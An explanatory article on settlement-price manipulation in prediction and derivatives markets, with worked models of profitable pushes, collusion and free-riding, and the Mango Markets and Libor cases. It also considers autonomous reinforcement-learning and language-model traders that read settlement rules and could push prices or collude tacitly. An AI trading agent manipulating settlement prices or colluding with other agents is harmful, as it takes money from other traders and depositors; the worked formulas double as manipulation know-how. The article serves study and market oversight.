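# How autonomous traders game a shared settlement rule, alone and together

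## What is a settlement rule, and what counts as gaming it?

A settlement rule is the formula or procedure that fixes what a contract pays when it ends. For example, the rule might be that a contract pays $1 if the price of some asset is above $100 at noon, and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds this contract can also trade the asset. If the price is $99.95 at 11:59, she can wait and probably lose, or buy enough of the asset to lift its price above $100 for a minute.

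The asset is the contract's underlying, and the $100 level is its strike. The contract is binary because it pays either a fixed sum or nothing, and cash-settled because it pays money based on a price instead of delivering the asset. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. A push is a trade in the underlying that someone makes to move the price, without expecting to profit from the trade itself.

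An invented example shows the appeal. Suppose that each 10,000 units the trader buys raise the price by 4 cents, and that she holds 10,000 contracts. Buying 20,000 units takes the price from $99.95 to $100.03, and she pays $99.99 a unit on average. After noon the price falls back and she sells at $99.95. She loses $800 on the asset and collects $10,000 on the contracts, before subtracting what she paid for the contracts.

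Contracts of this kind trade in large amounts on prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts on future events. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts the combined monthly volume of the two biggest, Kalshi and Polymarket, at under $5 billion in September 2025, rising to about $24 billion by April 2026. The fastest-growing contracts on these markets pay out based on asset prices, and Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts run for as little as five minutes. Older exchanges have followed with similar contracts that have their own settlement rules. Nasdaq's binary options on its Nasdaq-100 index pay $100 and settle on the exchange's closing auction. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average price over the last 30 seconds or the last minute, with larger trades counting for more.

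An election contract does not have this weakness, or not in the same form. Traders create prices by trading, but Dai and colleagues note that the established prediction-market contracts settle on elections, policy decisions and sporting results, which are outside the traders' control.

### Benchmarks and oracles

Many contracts settle on a benchmark, a published reference price computed from trades or reports. Libor was long the main benchmark for interest rates, and the S&P 500 is one for shares. The law article *Benchmark Manipulation* argues that benchmarks are much easier to manipulate than the prices they summarize, because each typically draws on a small slice of the market. In its example, a currency benchmark reflects two minutes of trades on a single venue. A manipulator can raise the benchmark by buying aggressively there, and sell elsewhere to offset much of what she buys.

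A contract that runs as software on a blockchain can't access outside prices, so it needs an oracle, a service that reports them. Chainlink, the oracle for Polymarket's short crypto contracts, combines prices from many exchanges. Several data firms each compute an average across the exchanges they cover, independent operators each take the middle value of those averages, and the network publishes the middle value across operators. Dai and colleagues point out that a trader may not need to move many exchanges at once, because arbitrageurs keep the price on the largest exchange and the combined price within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. A large enough move on one exchange can therefore carry the combined price over a nearby strike.

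### Three ways to game a rule

Pushing is the one method that requires only a trading account. It works wherever the settlement value comes from trades, and it costs money because the manipulator has to buy high and sell low in a real market.

Traders can game a settlement rule by misreporting when the rule relies on figures they submit. Libor averaged banks' own estimates of what they would have to pay to borrow, so a bank with contracts on the rate could gain by submitting a convenient figure, without making any trades to move the rate. The risk of a false report is getting caught, so the defences differ from those against manipulative trading. They are audits, penalties, and formulas that discard extreme submissions.

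The remaining way to game the rule is to influence whoever decides the outcome. A contract on whether a ceasefire held until Friday has no price to settle against, so somebody must rule on what happened. Holders can lobby, bribe or threaten that person. If the ruling comes from a vote, they can try to acquire votes.

A well-timed trade is not always manipulation. Somebody who buys the asset at 11:59 may have news about it, or may be hedging, which means trading to cancel a risk she already carries. A dealer who has sold the noon contract loses if the price ends above $100, and buying the asset offsets part of that loss. A contract holder who wants to push the price above $100 also buys the asset. The two purchases look alike from outside, although the dealer's buying works against the dealer's own contract position. Dai and colleagues therefore identify likely manipulators by their realized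 profits, and they acknowledge that this does not directly observe intent.

Intent is an even worse guide when the trader is software. It is more useful to look at how the trade benefits the trader. An informed purchase makes money because the asset is worth more than its price, and a hedge reduces risk. A push loses money on the asset and benefits the trader only by changing the settlement value. This distinction applies equally well to people and programs. U.S. law also holds exchanges to a standard that doesn't depend on a trader's intent, requiring every contract they list to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

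### Alone, together, or on someone else's push

The trader in the noon example acts alone. She holds the contracts, pays to push the price and keeps the proceeds. Several traders can also form a coalition, choosing their actions jointly and sharing what they make. One member might hold the contracts while another, with more money or an account on a better exchange, buys the asset.

A trader can also profit from a manipulation in which she has no part, so profit is poor evidence that she took part. If one holder pushes the price over $100, every other holder of the same contract also collects $1 without spending anything on the push. A less obvious beneficiary, in the model of Dai and colleagues, is the market maker, the dealer who quotes prices at which others can buy and sell the contract, even though the market maker has not agreed to anything or pushed the price. Once someone has bought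 the contract, dealers in the underlying asset treat a late purchase of it as a possible push and raise their price by less than they otherwise would. The closing price is therefore slightly less favorable to all buyers of the contract. A manipulator can make up for this with her push, but an ordinary buyer cannot, and part of the ordinary buyer's loss goes to the market maker who sold her the contract.

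Researchers need a reference point to tell joint action from separate action, and most studies use the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no trader gains by changing only its own. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) gives an example from work by Budish and colleagues on high-speed trading. Two firms each decide whether to pay for faster connections. If the rival stays slow, a fast firm can trade against the rival's outdated prices. If the rival is fast, it can do the same to a slow firm. Investing is better in both cases, so both firms invest, and competition removes the gains. Both would be richer if both had stayed slow, but neither can reach that outcome by changing only its own choice.

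Now let the race repeat. Say that a round is worth 10 to each firm if both stay slow and 5 to each if both invest, and that a lone investor earns 15 while its rival gets nothing. Each firm stays slow for as long as the other does, and invests forever after the first betrayal. A firm that breaks ranks gains 5 once and loses 5 in every later round. If a firm gives each round a weight *d* relative to the one before, restraint is worth 10/(1 − *d*) and betrayal is worth 15 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint wins once *d* reaches one half. This is tacit collusion: the firms restrain competition without agreeing or communicating, and the threat of punishing whoever deviates sustains it. The punishing response is called enforcement. (Restraint backed by such a threat is itself a Nash equilibrium of the repeated race, which is why the competitive reference point is normally the equilibrium of a single round.)

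High profits alone do not prove any of this. When a market has few traders, each can earn a good margin even in the single-round equilibrium. Learning programs may also earn above the competitive level because none has yet learned that undercutting the others would be profitable. In that case, no threat of retaliation keeps them from undercutting, and one better-trained entrant would end the restraint.

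Acting alike doesn't prove that traders have an agreement either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trading competition in which 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same crypto token within one hour. They all ran on the same language model and traded the same twelve tokens, which could cause such a rush without any agreement between them. To show an agreement, researchers need evidence of enforcement, which they can test for by making one trader deviate and watching what its rivals do.

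A strategy can be part of an equilibrium and still be manipulative. In Dai and colleagues' model, a lone manipulator pushes the price in equilibrium, even though market makers know how often to expect it.

### Two kinds of autonomous trader

Most trading software consists of fixed-rule bots, which are neither of the two kinds that matter here. A fixed-rule bot follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as buying on one exchange and selling on another when their prices differ by more than the fees. It can push a settlement price, but only if somebody programmed it to.

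A reinforcement-learning trader learns its strategy by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the market, usually as numbers, and chooses an action such as buying, selling or waiting. It then receives a reward, typically its profit. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, used two such algorithms. In one, a neural network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the trader learns to take the action with the highest estimate. The other directly raises the probability of actions that did better than a baseline, without making these estimates. Zheng trained an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd follower in the same simulated environment, each with a different reward function. Because the manipulator was built to manipulate, its behavior doesn't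 show whether a trader rewarded only for profit would learn to manipulate too.

A language-model trader uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make its decisions. Ordinary software sends the model a written description of the situation, the model replies with an action, and the software checks the action and sends the order. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six leading models this way on Kalshi with $10,000 each, repeating the cycle every 15 to 45 minutes. Each model received current prices, its own holdings, its recent wins and losses, and the contracts' settlement rules. It could also search the web and keep notes.

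The two kinds of trader differ in that last input. A reinforcement-learning trader ordinarily learns about the settlement rule only through its effect on rewards, so it has to push the settlement price successfully by chance before it can learn to do so. A language-model trader can read the rule, and its training text probably included accounts of people who gamed similar ones. In the experimental market of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), the software even calculated the price impact of possible trades for the models. An agent in the noon example would need the same calculation for the underlying, and an account to trade it. The models in *Prediction Arena* had no such account, and their tools let them trade only in the prediction markets.

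How a language model trades depends heavily on the software around it. Barton and colleagues found that agents picked the third-ranked asset on a list of top gainers 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, because the display showed only the top three. Any finding about a language model's trading therefore partly reflects its instructions, its display and its permitted actions.

### How far they trade in live markets

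Autonomous agents are rare in wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with one another. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, describes AI there as a component of larger rule-based systems, forecasting prices or choosing a venue under human supervision. Its practitioners do not believe that generative AI is trading directly, and they call autonomous AI-to-AI interaction "not yet a reality". In ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the EU's securities regulator, only 10 of the 836 uses of AI that firms reported were in algorithmic trading, and 3 were in high-frequency trading. However, the answers date from the third quarter of 2025, and well over half came from firms with fewer than 50 staff. In November 2026, traders still called their software replacements "a long way off" (St. Clair, *Agentic traders ‘a long way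 off,’ say their human counterparts*, 2026).

The fullest record of agents trading retail crypto comes from Barton and colleagues, who operated the agents they describe. Between 26 February and 18 March 2026, 3,505 agents traded about $20 million in volume with their users' real money. Users set limits and wrote strategies, but only the agents could choose ordinary purchases and sales, according to the group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026). Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. A second fleet, which traded mostly with play money from June, also lost, and neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. The six models in *Prediction Arena* lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. Agents that forecast badly could still push a settlement price, since that takes money and a known settlement rule but no skill at forecasting.

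AI agents are gaining wider access to markets. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the broker Public began letting customers' AI agents trade Kalshi's contracts in September 2026. The Block's *Binance Intelligence* cites the research arm of Binance, the largest crypto exchange, as saying that automated trades made up 3.14% of its volume in the week ending 19 October 2026. "Automated" is a loose term, and Binance sells tools for agents.

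Trading records rarely show which kind of trader is behind an account. On Kalshi's election markets, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), traders with more than 5,000 trades make up 0.2% of users and 78.7% of dollar volume. They either watch the market constantly or use algorithms, which could be of any type. Blockchains publish every transaction, but this does not establish which kind of trader made it. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined ten crypto projects that advertised AI investment agents and found only three actively trading pooled funds. They could not verify whether the software in those three had acted by itself or a person had signed the trades.

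## When does it pay one trader to push the settlement price?

Pushing the settlement price is profitable when the trader's contracts gain more than her trade in the underlying loses. For example, suppose she holds *q* cash-settled contracts that each pay the settlement price, so each pays one dollar more for every dollar the price rises. Just before settlement, she buys *x* units of the underlying. Each unit raises the price by λ, the price impact, so her purchase raises it by λ*x*. After settlement, the price falls back to its original level, and she sells.

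Her contracts gain *q*λ*x*. She overpays by λ*x* on each of *x* units, so the trade loses λ*x*², and her profit is *q*λ*x* − λ*x*². Each extra unit adds a constant *q*λ to the value of her contracts. But it also raises the price of all her other units, so it adds about 2λ*x* to the loss, an amount that grows as she buys more. Her profit is highest where the two amounts are equal, at *x* = *q*/2, and is then λ*q*²/4.

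Suppose a trader holds 100 contracts, and each unit she buys raises the price by one cent. If she buys 50 units, the price rises by 50 cents. Her contracts gain $50 and the trade loses $25, so she keeps $25. If she bought 100 units instead, the contracts would gain $100 and the trade would lose $100, so she would break even.

With 200 contracts, she would buy 100 units, move the price by a dollar and make a $100 profit. Doubling the position quadruples the profit, because each cent of movement is worth twice as much to her and so she moves the price twice as far. A single trader with 1,000 contracts therefore makes a hundred times as much from pushing the price as a trader with 100.

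A trader's position also determines which way she pushes. Somebody who has sold contracts gains from a low settlement price, so she pushes by selling the underlying. Onur and Reiffen (2019) model a futures market in which traders can hedge, and likewise find that the incentive to move the settlement price depends on the trader's position in the contract. Once a trader holds contracts, what she paid for them doesn't affect whether she should push.

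The loss of λ*x*² assumes that she pays the final price on every unit, as she would in an auction. In continuous trading the earlier units cost less, so she overpays by only half of the rise on average, as the trader in the noon example did, and loses λ*x*²/2. Her best push is then *q*, and her profit doubles to λ*q*²/2.

### Why a deep market helps

The size of the best push does not depend on λ, the amount each unit moves the price. If the market were ten times as deep, so that each unit moved the price by a tenth of a cent, the gain and the loss from any given push would both shrink to a tenth. The trader with 100 contracts would still buy 50 units, for a profit of $2.50.

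This changes once trading has any cost besides price impact. If fees are 20 cents a unit, the best push in the original market falls from 50 units to 40, and the profit from $25 to $16. In a market five times as deep, even the first unit adds only 20 cents to the value of the contracts, which the fee cancels out, so she does better to leave the price alone.

Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, studies a different deterrent, that the manipulator ends up with more of the asset than she wants. In the model, an auction sets the benchmark, and each trader has a demand curve showing how much she buys at each price. Her "capacity share" is the slope of her own demand curve divided by the slope of the whole market's. In equilibrium, the extra units she buys roughly equal her capacity share times the number of contracts she holds. A trader with a tenth of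 the market's capacity and 100 contracts buys about 10 extra units, compared with 50 in the simple derivation. When many others are ready to sell to her, she has more of the asset than she wants long before the price moves much.

A contract market can therefore be much bigger than the market it settles on without giving anyone much reason to push the settlement price, as long as no single trader is large in the underlying market. Zhang estimates that the largest trader's capacity share ranges from about a tenth to a third across U.S. contract markets. With a share near a tenth, contract volume can reach about ten times the underlying volume before manipulation substantially distorts the benchmark, but with a share near a third, manipulation may be a concern even when the two volumes are similar.

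In the same paper, Zhang's model predicts very different effects of manipulation on two benchmarks. For the London gold price, Zhang assumes that the auction's participants held contracts on five to ten times the gold that changes hands there. Manipulation would then add variance equal to only 4–15% of the normal variance in gold's price from one auction to the next. For the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility that the Chicago Board Options Exchange computes from option prices, the model predicts that manipulation adds about 22 times as much variance as true changes in volatility do. Some of the options in the formula hardly trade except on settlement days. Both predictions depend on how large the traders' positions really are.

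### Contracts with a strike

A binary contract changes the calculation because a small move in the price can earn either the full payout or nothing. Suppose the contract pays if the price reaches the strike, and the price is a distance *d* below it. The trader must buy *d*/λ units to reach the strike, and she overpays by *d* on each, so the push costs her *d*²/λ.

If the settlement price is $20 short of the level at which a trader's contracts pay, and each unit she buys raises it by $2, she needs to buy 10 units and loses $20 on each. If she holds 1,000 contracts that pay $1 each, she loses $200 to collect $1,000. Pushing the price further would increase her loss without increasing the payout.

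The cost grows with the square of the distance to the strike, while the payout stays fixed. At $40 away, crossing the strike costs $800, and beyond about $45 it costs more than the contracts pay. A manipulator therefore wants the price to be close to the strike near settlement, or a very large number of contracts. A thin market also helps. If each unit moved the price by only 50 cents, covering the $20 would take 40 units and cost $800.

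She can't be sure that moving the price by exactly $20 will be enough, because other people are trading in the same seconds. For a $10 margin, she has to move it by $30, which costs $450. Without the margin, a small unrelated sale could leave her with worthless contracts and the loss on the asset.

The price of the contracts does matter to a trader deciding whether to buy them and then push the settlement price. A contract that looks likely to lose is cheap. If it trades at 20 cents, 1,000 contracts cost $200. Adding the $200 cost of the push, she spends $400 to collect $1,000. However, buying many contracts may raise their price and alert dealers in the underlying.

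### How a push passes as ordinary trading

So far λ has been fixed, but dealers choose how far to move their prices after a purchase. A dealer who knew that an order was meant to push the settlement price would have no reason to raise the price in response.

Older schemes for manipulating futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) relied on physical delivery. In a corner, for example, the manipulator buys up the goods that the sellers of the contract have promised to deliver, and the sellers must then pay whatever she asks. Cash settlement makes this impossible, but Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that a trader with no information about the asset can still expect a profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset to move the settlement price.

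Their model has two periods, one for building the futures position and one for trading the asset. Some traders know something about the asset's value, and others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The dealers can't tell these orders apart. Any purchase might come from someone who knows the asset is worth more, so the dealers raise the price somewhat for all purchases, including the manipulator's.

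The dealers know manipulators exist, but they don't know whether a particular manipulator's contracts gain from a high price or a low one. If they knew that she held 100 contracts and would gain from a high price, they would subtract the purchase they expected from her, and her purchase would not push the price too high. She would still have to buy, because the dealers would subtract the expected purchase even if she didn't make it, and the price would then end too low.

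The uninformed futures traders lose money. As Dai and colleagues summarize the model, market makers break even, the market in the asset becomes more liquid, and its price remains as informative as before. Liquidity improves because the pushes make any given purchase less likely to come from an informed trader, so market makers move the price less in response. Informed traders can then trade more heavily without giving themselves away, so the price doesn't become less informative. Kumar and Seppi describe manipulation as a form of "noise trading" that the market generates by itself.

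The extra liquidity also limits the manipulator's gain because it lowers λ. Rival manipulators reduce that gain further, and in the model profits fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows.

In Dai and colleagues' model of binary contracts, however, the closing price does become less informative. The manipulator stays out of some rounds so that dealers do not discount late purchases too heavily.

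### When the price does not simply fall back

The basic derivation assumes that the price returns to its starting level before the trader sells. If half the rise lasts until she has sold, she loses half as much on a trade of the same size. For the trader with 100 contracts and a one-cent impact, the best push doubles to 100 units and the profit doubles to $50. Part of the rise may well last, because dealers who mistook her order for an informed one have no reason to lower their prices until they learn otherwise.

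The sale can also add to her loss. If she sells everything at once after the price has fallen back, she pushes the price below where it started. If selling moves the price as much as buying did, the loss on the trade doubles. The best push is then 25 units, and the profit is $12.50.

She also does not know what price she will get for the asset. Her contracts have already settled, so nothing offsets a fall in the asset's price while she still owns it. In the original example, an unrelated 50-cent drop would wipe out the $25 profit, and an unrelated 50-cent rise would double it. Such moves cancel out on average, so the risk deters only a trader who dislikes large losses or cannot fund them.

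On a blockchain, a large push can cost less per cent of movement than a small one. Many tokens trade in pools, where a formula sets the price from the amounts of two assets that the pool holds. A trader who buys from a pool and sells back before anybody else trades moves the price up and back down through the same series of prices, so she loses only the fees. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) shows that in a common type of pool these fees rise less than proportionally with the distortion. The trader may also pay a fixed cost for each price she manipulates, such as a payment to have her transaction placed in the right order. She doesn't necessarily need her own capital, because she can take a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction.

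When costs behave like this, the trader does best to either leave the price alone or move it as far as she can, and a moderate push such as *q*/2 is no longer the best choice.

### Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets by pushing a price. Mango Markets was a crypto exchange that ran as software on a blockchain and also lent to its users. The U.S. derivatives regulator, the CFTC, sued him and gave its account of the scheme in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023).

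Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put $5 million into each. He used one to buy over 400 million contracts on MNGO, the Mango exchange's token, at about 4 cents each, and the other to sell the same number, making him his own counterparty. The contracts were perpetuals, which track a price but never expire. Mango valued them continuously using an oracle that averaged MNGO's price on three other exchanges.

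He then bought MNGO on all three exchanges within half an hour. On one exchange, where about 120,000 tokens normally traded in an hour, he bought more than a million for just over $75,000, and the price rose from 4 cents to 45. On Mango the price reached 54 cents. Each one-cent rise in the oracle's price added over $4 million to the value of the long position in his buying account, so the cost of the tokens hardly mattered. That position rose from about $19 million to over $200 million on paper. The selling account lost heavily, but it could not lose more than its $5 million deposit.

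A perpetual has no settlement date, and the price would not stay up for long. Eisenberg got the money out by borrowing $114 million against the inflated position, nearly everything the platform had to lend. The price then dropped to about 2 cents, below where it had started, and the collateral was worth almost nothing. Other users, whose deposits he had borrowed, bore the loss. The next day he offered to return about $51 million if Mango agreed, among other things, not to pursue a criminal investigation. He eventually gave back over $67 million, according to Godfrey in *Mango Markets Hacker Avraham Eisenberg's Fraud Charges Dismissed*.

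Eisenberg publicly called all this a "highly profitable trading strategy" and maintained that it was legal. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions in May 2025. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale that Mondaq republished, explains that the judge found Eisenberg had manipulated the price but vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to retry those two counts.

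The judge acquitted him outright of wire fraud because that charge requires a false statement and the court found insufficient evidence of one. Mango had no terms of service, and its software valued the collateral automatically. The judge did not rule that whatever the code permits is lawful. WilmerHale points out that the court judged the token purchases on the other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and in doing so gave no weight to what Mango's software allowed.

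Prosecutors have appealed the wire-fraud acquittal, arguing that the word "borrow" itself implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide spelled out borrowers' obligations, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that another New York judge relied on the Mango decision on 16 November 2026, when she acquitted two brothers accused of taking about $25 million from automated crypto traders.

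## What changes when several traders hold contracts on the same price?

Pushing the price benefits every trader who holds the same contract, so each of them wants somebody else to pay for it.

The following calculation is an illustration, not the result of a study. Ann and Beth each hold 100 contracts that pay the settlement price, so both want it to be high. Each unit of the underlying that either buys raises the price by one cent (λ = 0.01). As in the one-trader calculation, orders fill at the final price, which falls back before the traders sell.

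If the price rises by 60 cents, Ann gains 60 cents on each contract and loses 60 cents on each unit she bought, so every unit cancels the gain on one contract. If she buys *a* units and Beth buys *b*, the price rises by λ(*a* + *b*), and Ann in effect earns that rise on 100 − *a* contracts. Her profit is λ(*a* + *b*)(100 − *a*).

Her best purchase is (100 − *b*)/2 units. She buys 50 units if Beth buys none, and half a unit less for every unit Beth buys. Beth makes the same calculation, and neither wants to change her order once both are buying 33.3 units. At this Nash equilibrium, the price rises by 66.7 cents and each earns $44.44.

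If Ann and Beth form a coalition, they are like a single trader with 200 contracts, who would buy half as many units as she has contracts. They buy 50 units each, the price rises by a dollar, and each earns $50. But Ann does better to buy only 25 if she knows that Beth will buy 50.

| | Ann buys | Beth buys | Price rise | Ann earns | Beth earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Beth pushes | 0 | 50 | $0.50 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
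| Each acts separately | 33.3 | 33.3 | $0.67 | $44.44 | $44.44 |
| Both keep to the joint push | 50 | 50 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Ann secretly cuts her purchase | 25 | 50 | $0.75 | $56.25 | $37.50 |

Ann is free-riding, because she collects on a price rise that Beth mostly paid for. Beth is tempted to do the same, so a promise that each will buy 50 units is not credible unless something makes cheating costly.

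Free-riding gets worse in larger groups. If ten traders hold 100 contracts each and act separately, each buys about 9 units and the price rises by 91 cents. As a coalition, they would buy 500 units in total and raise the price by $5. Traders of this size who act separately never buy more than 100 units in total, however many there are.

### When the threat of punishment holds a joint push together

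The game has the same structure as a Cournot duopoly, the textbook model in which two firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as their total output grows. Ann's "output", *u*, is the number of contracts whose gain she has not cancelled by buying a unit of the underlying, and Beth's is *v*. The price rises by λ(200 − *u* − *v*), and Ann earns that rise on *u* contracts. Two Cournot firms produce more than a cartel would because each ignores how its output lowers the price the other receives. Similarly, Ann and Beth each ignore how their buying benefits the other, so they buy less of the underlying than would maximize their combined profit.

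Now suppose they play in every settlement round, and each responds to any cheating by acting separately forever. Cheating gains Ann $6.25 once and costs her $5.56 in every later round. If *d* is again the weight of each round relative to the one before, keeping to the joint push is worth 50/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 56.25 + 44.44*d*/(1 − *d*). The joint push holds only if *d* is at least 9/17, or about 0.53, which is also the threshold for a Cournot duopoly with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs.

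When contracts settle every day or every five minutes, money in the next round is worth almost as much as money now. The weight a trader puts on the next round then mostly reflects the chance that it will happen, since a partner may leave the market or run out of funds. The arrangement can be tacit, which is why researchers ask whether learning algorithms could reach it on their own.

With ten traders, the threshold rises to about 0.75, and the most profitable way to cheat changes from buying less to selling. A member who expects the other nine to buy 450 units does best to sell them 175 units at the inflated price and buy the units back when the price falls. She earns about $756, compared with $250 for a loyal member.

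### Traders on opposite sides

Suppose instead that Beth has sold 100 contracts, so she pushes the price down while Ann pushes it up. The more Beth sells, the more Ann must buy to protect her contracts, and they stop only when Ann is buying 100 units and Beth is selling 100. These trades cancel out, so the price doesn't move. Neither trader earns anything from her contracts or her trade, and both pay trading fees.

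With a fee of 20 cents a unit, Ann and Beth each trade 80 units and lose $16. Neither can safely stop alone, because if Ann stayed out while Beth sold 80 units, the price would fall by 80 cents and Ann would lose $80 on her contracts.

A truce would save both of them the fees, but, as with a joint push, each has a reason to cheat. If Beth stays out, Ann can buy 40 units and make $16. If each responds to cheating by pushing in every later round, the truce holds when *d* is at least one half. Ann could also sell her contracts to Beth, which would close both positions and remove any reason to push.

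### Traders who see a push coming

A trader can make money from a push without holding any contracts. Suppose Beth has none but knows Ann holds 100. Beth sells the underlying at the price Ann has raised and buys it back after the price falls. In equilibrium, Ann buys 66.7 units, Beth sells 33.3, and the price rises by only 33.3 cents. Each earns $11.11, whereas Ann would have earned $25 if nobody had foreseen her push.

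Beth makes as much as Ann, although Beth has no contracts. Without fees, the two always earn equal amounts in this game. If they hold *Q* contracts between them, counting sold contracts as negative, each earns λ*Q*²/9. That gives each of them $44.44 when both hold 100 on the same side, $11.11 when one holds 100 and the other holds none, and nothing when they hold 100 each on opposite sides.

Currency dealers face a similar problem. *Front-Running and Collusion in Forex Trading* (Evans, 2019) models dealers who trade ahead of orders from their own and other dealers' customers. *Dealer Trading at the Fix* (Osler and Turnbull, 2017) models dealers at the London 4 pm fix, a major currency benchmark. In this second model, dealers free-ride by trading ahead of one another, and collusion is profitable because it prevents this.

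Another model of the fix, *Banging the close*, starts with traders who only exchange information about their orders. Trading ahead of customers and manipulating the benchmark together can be a Nash equilibrium in this model. This suggests that seemingly innocent information-sharing may support very stable collusion. In the game between Ann and Beth, by contrast, the joint push is not an equilibrium of a single round, and its stability depends entirely on what happens afterwards.

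### When partners cannot see each other's trades

The threat of punishment works only if Beth can tell that Ann has cheated. Suppose Beth sees the settlement price but not Ann's trades. The price should rise by a dollar if Ann cooperates and by 75 cents if she cheats, but unrelated buying and selling also move it.

Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 for firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. In their model, the firms restrict output until the price drops below a set level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand sometimes sets off price wars. The firms have to carry out these price wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

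Suppose that unrelated trading shifts the price by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and that Ann and Beth give up on the joint push for good the first time the price rises by less than 50 cents. Even if neither cheats, this noise has about a 16% chance of ending their partnership in each round. Cheating raises that chance to about 31%.

An honest partnership lasts about six rounds on average and is worth $5.56 a round more than acting separately, or about $35 in total. Cheating once gains Ann $6.25 but raises the chance of losing that $35 by 15 percentage points, an expected loss of about $5.25. She therefore cheats even if she values future profits as much as present ones. A different trigger or a smaller joint push might work better, but noise makes any such partnership harder to sustain.

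### Zhang's model of competing manipulators

Ann and Beth know each other's positions, but real manipulators often lack that information. In a 2021 revision of the contract-market paper, Zhang models traders who keep their positions private and may be on either side of a contract. Each trader is exposed to a risk, such as the price of oil, and buys or sells contracts to hedge it. The traders then bid for the underlying asset in an auction, and the auction price settles the contracts.

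As in the earlier version, traders push less when the auction is more competitive. With *n* identical traders, each bids for 1/(*n* − 1) extra units per contract she holds, so each of five traders holding 100 contracts bids for 25 extra units.

Some traders push the price up and others push it down, so the settlement price is right on average but noisier. The noise shrinks quickly as more traders compete. Zhang's formula implies that going from five traders to ten reduces its variance by about 72%, even if the market's total capacity to absorb the asset and the size of each trader's contract positions stay the same.

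Zhang also gives a rule of thumb for spotting a vulnerable market. Traders come to the auction with stocks of the asset and trade to adjust them, which also moves the price. In an auction with *n* similar traders, pushes and this ordinary trading contribute equally to the price's variance when contract positions are typically *n* − 2 times as large as those stocks. With ten traders, contract positions would have to be eight times as large.

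The traders can end up worse off. Each expects to push the price in her own favor, so she has a reason to hold more contracts than she needs for hedging. But the other traders also distort the price at which her contracts settle. In one of Zhang's examples, with five traders, the traders lose more from the added risk than they gain from pushing the price. Hedgers who cannot trade the asset also lose, so limiting the traders' positions would benefit everybody.

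In one example with different parameters, three traders profit from manipulation but would profit more if they all held fewer contracts. In another, they would all gain by holding more contracts and pushing the price harder, because each also makes money by trading against the others' pushes, as Beth did when she had no contracts.

Zhang's traders act independently, and the paper leaves collusion to future work. Zhang does point out that the traders have a reason to collude, since a push by one benefits everybody else on the same side, and that colluding traders would push harder per contract. Ann and Beth's move from 33.3 units each to 50 is a small example of this harder push.

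### Libor: favors between banks

Libor was calculated from figures that banks submitted, not from trades, so a bank could help a partner without making a costly purchase. If a trader had no position of his own that day, his only risk in helping was getting caught.

Sixteen banks submitted figures for dollar Libor between 2005 and 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) on the Swiss bank UBS. The rules required them to ignore their own derivatives positions. The formula discarded extreme submissions, so a bank acting alone could not move the rate far, and a trader who wanted a bigger move had to recruit other banks.

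The CFTC's order against UBS describes how one senior yen trader had his own bank's staff submit the figures he wanted. He also persuaded traders at four or more other banks to ask their colleagues to do the same, and used at least five brokers to spread false market information to banks on the panel. He gave brokers business in return. On a few occasions, the CFTC found, he and a trader at another bank made two trades that were identical except in direction, which left neither with a position but generated commissions.

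In September 2008, a UBS trader asked a yen trader at Deutsche Bank, who also made submissions, for a low six-month rate. The Deutsche trader agreed, although he had no position that depended on the rate that day. The UBS trader promised to return the favor, and the next day he offered the Deutsche trader a deal, citing the help. The CFTC's *Examples of Misconduct from Written Communications* includes these messages from Deutsche Bank.

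The two men also cooperated when their positions conflicted. In June 2009 the UBS trader needed a high six-month rate for two more weeks, while the Deutsche trader wanted it lower. They agreed to keep it high for those weeks and bring it down afterwards. In July the UBS trader wanted to make a trade with the Deutsche trader to reduce his own risk, but the Deutsche trader objected because he needed a high rate that day. They added another trade between themselves to cancel the effect of that day's rate, much as Ann and Beth could cancel their contracts.

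Monitoring was easier than in the noisy game because the traders could see individual banks' submissions and did not have to infer from the final rate whether a partner had kept a promise. In May 2009, the day after asking for a higher figure, the UBS trader told his partner that only the partner's bank and one other had changed their submissions.

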